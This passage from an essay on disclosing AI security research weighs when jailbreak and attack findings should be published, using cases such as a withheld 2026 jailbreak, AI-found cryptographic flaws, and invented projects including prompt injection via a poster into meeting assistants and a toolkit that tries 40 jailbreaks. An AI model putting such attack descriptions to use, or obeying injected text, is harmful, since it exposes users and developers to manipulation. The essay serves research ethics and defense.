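Katie Moussouris, the security expert who considered the reported work ordinary defense, appears to have been the only outside specialist who read Amazon's report before the controls ended. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the behavior without making the model worse at repairing software. She also pointed out that export controls couldn't reach foreign and open-weight models, many of which she expected to catch up within months. She had seen a similar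 mistake in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, restricted "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they covered people reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She took part in the years of negotiation that won exemptions for defensive work.

About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. Kahn countered that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use similar requests to look for targets. That is true, but it matters only if Fable 5 did this better than the alternatives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes later tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood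 to benefit from that result, but it matches what Moussouris and the letter's signatories had said. In terms of the earlier calculation, *h*, the extra harm each attacker can do, was close to zero.

*The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on LessWrong, took a middle position. It found no real jailbreak, but argued that the White House needs the power to order such a model offline and deserves some deference when it declares an emergency. This seems right for the first day or two, since officials who receive an alarming report in the evening can't test it properly by morning. A shutdown lasting weeks is harder to justify when other models can do the same thing.

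The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so defenders lost something, as Moussouris had predicted.

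Amazon's finding had these effects without being published. Private reporting kept the details from attackers, but also from nearly everyone who could have judged how serious the finding was. If the finder, the developer and a government laboratory had spent a few days testing the finding together, they could have compared Fable 5 with other models before anyone lost access. Anthropic has since promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and has opened a program for outside researchers to report them.

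### How serious is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score each one on four criteria:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | It lets people do much more than they can with existing tools |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack |
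| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort to use |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known or easy to find |

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, so a scale like this could have given officials a reason to wait.

The scale measures how urgently a developer should repair a jailbreak, and a high score isn't always a reason against publishing it. A widely known technique scores high on discoverability, but another paper on it adds little harm because *c*, the share of attackers who already have it, is high. Publishing an obscure technique could do more harm, even though it scores low on discoverability. A researcher deciding what to release can use the other three criteria unchanged but has to reverse the discoverability score.

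### Cryptographic weaknesses with the methods withheld

The second case of 2026 involved flaws that take far longer to repair. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that tests of unreleased models had led researchers at each company, working separately, to flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical, so users have to move to different algorithms instead of installing a patch. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

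Anthropic had been more open about findings that threatened nobody immediately. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from earlier in the year, describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In November the company privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. It published the results on November 30. A new group of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found no practical break in the standards people use.

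Even that fairly careful release caused alarm. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes how rumors spread for days before the results came out and people took the review group's new website as a sign of catastrophe. She concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice when the result turns out to be harmless, but the December weaknesses affect algorithms in current use, and organizations need a reason to start an expensive migration early.

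The official warnings in December about the encryption flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found were confusing. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements. When officials withhold the details, readers have only the wording to go on, so agencies that plan to say little need to agree on the wording before they issue a warning.

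The two companies defended their research by citing Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner who also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing a discovery when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open attempts to break it, and that slowing legitimate research does not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also argues that no one can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies.

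Her argument is a good defense of looking for the weaknesses, and it also suggests that withholding the methods will work only for a while. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, and if they found the same weaknesses, a third company with a similar model probably could too. The announcement makes this more likely, because skilled people can learn from it that the search is worth the effort. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to accept this. They point out in their statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Secrecy is still useful if it lasts until the most important systems have moved, but it can't protect messages that someone has already recorded if the weakness makes them readable.

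The Rupture Brief, a small news outlet, raised a different worry. It warned that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming confined to two AI companies and the officials they consult. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness for as long as other countries rely on the affected algorithms. There is no public evidence that it has used these weaknesses. But a foreign bank has to decide how fast to replace its systems using advice from people who won't share everything they know and may have other interests.

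The only check from outside the United States has come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technical officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. But the agency is a close partner of the NSA and got its information from an NSA briefing. The companies could also show the methods to independent cryptographers without publishing them, as Anthropic did in November. Those reviewers could say whether the newer standards avoid the problem, which matters to everyone now paying to adopt them.

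The joint statement also gives no date or condition for publishing the methods. Coordinated disclosure includes an agreed time for telling the public, partly so that those who hold a secret can't keep it for their own use. A fixed date would be risky because nobody knows how long the migration will take. The companies could instead promise to publish once a stated share of critical systems has migrated, or as soon as there is good evidence that attackers have found the weaknesses themselves.

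## How much should the novelty of an attack count?

Researchers choose which attack to work on months before they decide how to share it. Many of them need papers at good conferences to get a doctorate, a job or a grant, so reviewers' preferences influence what they study. Reviewers usually want something new, and a new attack is one of the easier kinds of novelty to demonstrate.

### Why attacks are easier to publish

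Zhang thinks this helps explain why attack papers outnumber defense papers. An attack paper needs only one success, which can come from a new method, a known method on a new target, or a test under untried conditions. Each new model or product is also a new target. After the GPT models appeared, for example, researchers published a surge of papers on how to tell whether a text was in a language model's training data. A review that Zhang cites found that many of these papers relied on weak or flawed tests.

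A defense paper has to show that attacks fail on many models, even when attackers adapt, and that the system remains useful. Zhang cites attacks that reconstruct private data from the updates devices send during joint training. These attacks often work best when the device computes each update from a single training example, but a defense also has to work under more realistic conditions. Defending can also be much more expensive than attacking. A laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring its hardware with ordinary equipment, while preventing this may require a redesigned chip. One defense can also interfere with another, as when making a model more robust weakens its privacy.

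Reputation adds to the imbalance. Zhang argues that people remember an attack as a discovery even after it stops working, but see a defense as a repair that somebody will eventually break.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang counted papers cited in literature reviews and had no data on rejected papers, so we can't tell whether reviewers reject more defenses or researchers submit fewer. Reviewers also aren't always strict with defenses. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes two papers with impossible results that a leading security conference accepted in successive years. One claimed that a classifier could recognize more than 60 percent of handwritten digits even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. But changes of that size can turn every picture into the same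 gray rectangle, which the classifier must always give the same label. With ten digits, it can then be right only about 10 percent of the time. The other paper reported results for changes of 2.5, which are impossible because a pixel can change by at most 1.

Carlini changed one line of the first paper's code, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. The defenders then added a component that their paper hadn't mentioned. He broke that version, and later a third, by changing one line each time. In this case, later attackers applied the high standard that Zhang describes, and the reviewers did not. This gives researchers another reason to prefer attacks, because a published defense can embarrass its designers, and a weak one is an easy target for the next attack paper.

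One argument Zhang considers against shifting rewards toward defense is that researchers have to map threats before they can defend against them, and that premature defenses may give people false confidence. Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years mapping some of these threats. This reply is convincing for image classifiers but less so for AI agents, which are much newer. Zhang accepts a moderate version of the argument, that some subfields still need more attacks while others need more defenses.

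The other argument is that the bottleneck is deployment. Existing defenses may be too slow, too expensive or too hard to fit into a product, and more papers won't change that. Zhang agrees that the field needs more engineering, better-maintained benchmarks and more secure hardware, but replies that if companies develop defenses privately, other people can't check or build on them. For current chatbots, the deployment argument seems stronger than Zhang allows, since FAR.AI found that some developers hadn't adopted protections that their competitors were already using. Zhang leaves open which incentives would help.

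### Rando's case against most jailbreak papers

Javier Rando goes further than Zhang and tells researchers to avoid new jailbreaks by default. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), he distinguishes between finding a new vulnerability and finding a better way to exploit a known one. He thinks the early jailbreak papers were valuable because they showed that refusal training was easy to get around. He also values GCG and the first methods that used one language model to jailbreak another.

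Many later papers, he says, slightly change a known method and report a success rate about five points higher. He compares this to the years research teams spent competing for the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. He notes that researchers still test models with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors, which suggests that the improvements taught them little. But they may also keep using GCG out of habit, or to compare their results with older ones. Iyer and colleagues found that a less familiar attack worked much more often than GCG on the same requests, so some newer attacks probably deserve more attention than they get.

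Rando sees research on buffer overflows as a model for a healthier field. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it, which can let an attacker take control. The well-known paper *Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit* explained how to exploit this. The important later work introduced fundamentally different ways to exploit overflows, or defenses such as a secret value in memory that an overflow would overwrite, which lets the program detect the damage. Researchers didn't publish hundreds of follow-up papers on further overflows.

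People kept finding individual overflows in large numbers, but they reported them to vendors and listed them in public databases. Someone who finds a routine jailbreak has fewer places to report it and get credit, so a conference paper is more attractive. The shared reporting channel that Longpre and colleagues proposed might therefore reduce the number of minor jailbreak papers more than advice to researchers would.

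Rando still wants some attack papers. He would accept one that breaks a model or defense that its developers claim is robust, as long as the test uses requests that the developer's policy forbids. He also wants papers on new kinds of weakness and on new products, such as agents and models that handle both text and images. He sees little point in another fictional scenario or another way to encode a request. He also doesn't think it useful to show that a small variation gets past the patch for one jailbreak, because everyone knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Customers who trust the patch may not know this, but a report to the developer would usually be enough to protect them.

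Rando also records three objections from colleagues. One is that authors judge the impact of their own work badly, so most will decide that their paper is the exception. He agrees, and suggests that authors ask colleagues and outside reviewers while a project is still an idea. This would work best if those reviewers and colleagues don't also depend on jailbreak papers for their careers.

Another objection is that incremental work trains people and builds a community that may eventually make a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would like those people to learn on problems where their work could matter more. People can also train without inventing a new attack. Carlini has offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next defense against adversarial examples at a top security conference before he does. A student who tried this would learn the same skills, and breaking the defense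 would correct a false claim.

The third objection is that AI systems may be getting safer. Rando attributes most of the improvement to the protections that companies build around their models. But if the objection is right, his advice becomes easier to follow. When most jailbreaks fail against a well-protected model, one that succeeds is more likely to reveal something new than another success against a weak model, which reveals almost nothing.

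### Realistic threats and measurable problems

A weakness can be new to researchers without being useful to any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticized well over fifty papers on defenses for image classifiers. Nearly all assumed the attacker received a random picture and could change it only slightly. The team looked for a real product whose attackers would face this limit and found none. People who illegally stream a boxing match make bigger changes, such as cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of AI.

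Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defense built for the artificial problem could give little protection outside it. Madry's team had built the best defense for handwritten digits, and nobody had broken it within the usual limit on changes to a picture. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background freely, provided the digit stayed readable, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a random line across the picture also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

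They concluded that any paper claiming to improve security should describe at least one real system, along with what its attackers want and what they can do. They praised earlier work on a spam filter that could cope with deliberately misspelled words, a trick spammers were already using.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed on some points. He and two colleagues had studied tiny changes as an easy-to-measure toy problem, hoping the solutions would apply more widely. They mostly didn't, but he still thought such work could be useful basic research. For security, he thought researchers should consider how often a system will face attackers and how easily they can find and repeat its errors. The paper reproduces a comparison in which one defense did better overall than an undefended classifier only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

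Researchers who jailbreak chatbots have largely done what Gilmer and colleagues asked, since they attack real products and allow almost any input. Rando, Jie Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this has made progress harder to achieve and measure. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the picture produces the wrong label, whereas success against a chatbot depends on whether its answer is harmful, which nobody has formally defined. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence produces harmful text but reveals no interesting weakness.

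Defenses are also harder to build. People are still better than programs at attacking language models, as the retest of chatbot defenses showed. Rando and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of searching through possible texts. Developers have therefore trained their models mainly on attacks they already knew, although OpenAI's automated attacker is an attempt to go beyond those.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a useless one. If a defense uses a filter similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Developers also change hosted models without announcing it, so two teams may unknowingly test different versions of the same model.

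These problems make small improvements especially hard to interpret. Suppose an old jailbreak works on 62 of 100 requests, and a new one works on 67 of another 100. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least five requests about half the time, and a judge's mistakes could easily widen it.

Rando and colleagues accept both exposing a real danger and improving scientific understanding as reasons for writing an attack paper, but they want authors to say which reason applies. A demonstration of clear and immediate danger can be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. Research aimed at understanding should study a narrower problem with a definite measure of success. This is compatible with what Gilmer and colleagues wanted, because they objected to papers that studied a toy problem but claimed to protect real products.

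The full title of *Position* overstates the case when it says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress." Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but say resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. The time an expert needs to break a system is a measure that falls between resistance to typical attacks and resistance to the worst ones. By that measure, AISI found a large improvement in protection against biological misuse. An attack paper would be more informative if it reported the time an expert needed along with the success rate.

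### Why Carlini breaks defenses

By 2024 Carlini had broken more than 30 published defenses, though he thinks some of the attacks they addressed were no practical threat. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he gave the example of a picture of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole. He said nobody needs protection from this, but it shows how easily someone can make a model fail in settings that matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which he wrote with Athalye and others, gives a related scientific reason to study such attacks. A classifier may beat people on ordinary pictures and then do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

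His practical reason is that people should know what risks they are taking. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), he discussed programs that subtly alter an artist's pictures so that image generators can't learn to copy the style. He said that adding a little more noise could often defeat these programs, and that sometimes just retraining the generator was enough. Artists who would have posted their pictures anyway lose nothing by using such a program, but more cautious artists may post only because of the promised protection and will be worse off when it fails. Artists also have to alter their pictures before they know how future generators will learn. A published break comes too late for pictures that are already online, but it can warn artists who haven't posted theirs.

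He also worries that the field will repeat its past. Willison (2024) quotes him on the simple task of labeling altered pictures correctly, where researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers and still struggled to find effective defenses. Defending chatbots is harder. This supports Zhang's call for better defense research, but it also suggests that paying people to write more defense papers could produce many more defenses that don't work.

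### New to science, to defenders or to attackers

Reviewers normally ask whether an attack is new to science. Its effect on security depends more on whether it is new to defenders, meaning the people who build, buy or rely on the system, and whether it is new to attackers. Several cases from earlier sections differ on these points:

| Finding | New to science? | New to defenders? | New to attackers? |
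|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection (2023) | Yes | Yes, it was a new class of failure | Probably, but it was of little use to them until agents could handle money |
| Retest of 12 chatbot defenses (2025) | Partly, because the searches were of known kinds | Yes, for anyone relying on those defenses | Probably only a little |
| Carlini's one-line change (2024) | No | Yes, for anyone planning to use the defense | Hardly |
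| A known role-play jailbreak with a slightly higher success rate | Barely | Barely | Barely |
| One-command tool for removing refusals (2025) | No | No | Not to experts, but it gave other people an ability they had lacked |
| Logs of offenders falsely claiming to own their targets (2026) | Partly | Yes, because they showed how often simple lies worked | No, offenders were already doing it |

Carlini called his one-line change so simple that it was "entirely uninteresting" as an attack, and said there was nothing new to learn from breaking the third version. A reviewer who looked only for a new method would have rejected the work, even though it would have shown a company considering the defense that the defense could be broken.

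The tool for removing refusals is nearly the opposite case. Defenders learned almost nothing about models from it, since the scientific finding was 17 months old, but production of uncensored models rose sharply when it was released. An academic reviewer could have dismissed it as routine engineering. A tool that makes a known attack usable by more people must therefore count as novel to attackers. Such a tool can increase *N*, the number of capable attackers in the earlier formula.

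An attack can also be new to offenders without being useful to them, since they tend to take the easiest route. Blue41's *jailbreaking playground*, an article by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, makes the same observation.

Studies of real offenders, such as the Talos logs, have an unusually good balance of benefit to risk. They can teach defenders a great deal, and the offenders already know most of what the studies describe. The main danger is that a report spreads one group's methods to others. Yet the offenders' methods are so simple that a reviewer who wants a new attack may be disappointed.

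### Choosing between three projects

Four questions cover most of what matters when someone chooses or reviews an attack project:

1. If the attack works, who will do something differently?
2. If it fails, will the result still be worth knowing?
3. What could an offender do after publication that they can't already do as easily?
4. Could a harmless test or a less detailed paper teach defenders the same thing?

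Here are three invented projects. In the story project, a student finds a new fictional setting that raises a jailbreak's success rate from 62 to 67 percent on older open-weight models. In the poster project, a team tests whether AI assistants that take notes in video meetings obey text on a poster behind one of the speakers. Nobody has tested this before, and the companies selling the assistants say the assistants ignore such text. In the toolkit project, a programmer builds a tool that tries 40 published jailbreaks on any model and picks the one that works best.

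| | Story | Poster | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would act on a success? | Almost nobody, since these models are known to be weak | The companies, and customers who hold confidential meetings | Small companies that test models before release |
| Is a failure worth knowing? | No | Yes, it would support the companies' claim | Yes, it would show which old attacks no longer work on a model |
| What would offenders gain? | Almost nothing | A way to mislead assistants until the companies fix them | Attacks they would otherwise have to collect and adapt |
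| Is there a safer version? | Yes, but there is little to protect | Yes, the poster can ask for a joke in the minutes, and the team can tell the companies first | Yes, the programmer can run the tests for identified customers |

Based on these answers, the poster project is the best use of a researcher's time. The story project isn't dangerous, but there is little reason to do it. The toolkit could be useful if the programmer limits who can run it.

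Reasonable people could disagree about all three. A supervisor might support the story project because the student needs a first publication. The starting success rate matters as much as the size of the gain. If the same student raised the success rate from zero to 5 percent on a model that its developer believed nobody could jailbreak, the paper would refute an important claim, and the developer would have good reason to act.

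Reviewers might disagree about whether the poster project is new. One could call it ordinary prompt injection, since researchers already know that models sometimes obey text in pictures. Another could answer that the product is new and that the people in the meeting don't know they are at risk. The team could help settle this by testing existing defenses. If those stop the attack, the companies mainly need a private report so they can adopt one. If they don't, defenders could learn something from a paper.

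People would disagree most about the toolkit, because whether to release it depends on numbers that nobody has. Those who expect many small companies and few offenders to use it would release it to everyone, while those who remember how quickly people adopted the tool for removing refusals would restrict it. AI can already turn a published attack into working code in half an hour, so neither offenders nor small companies would gain much from the toolkit.

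A conference would probably reject the toolkit for lack of novelty, and the programmer could then immediately put it online without any reviewer having asked who would use it.
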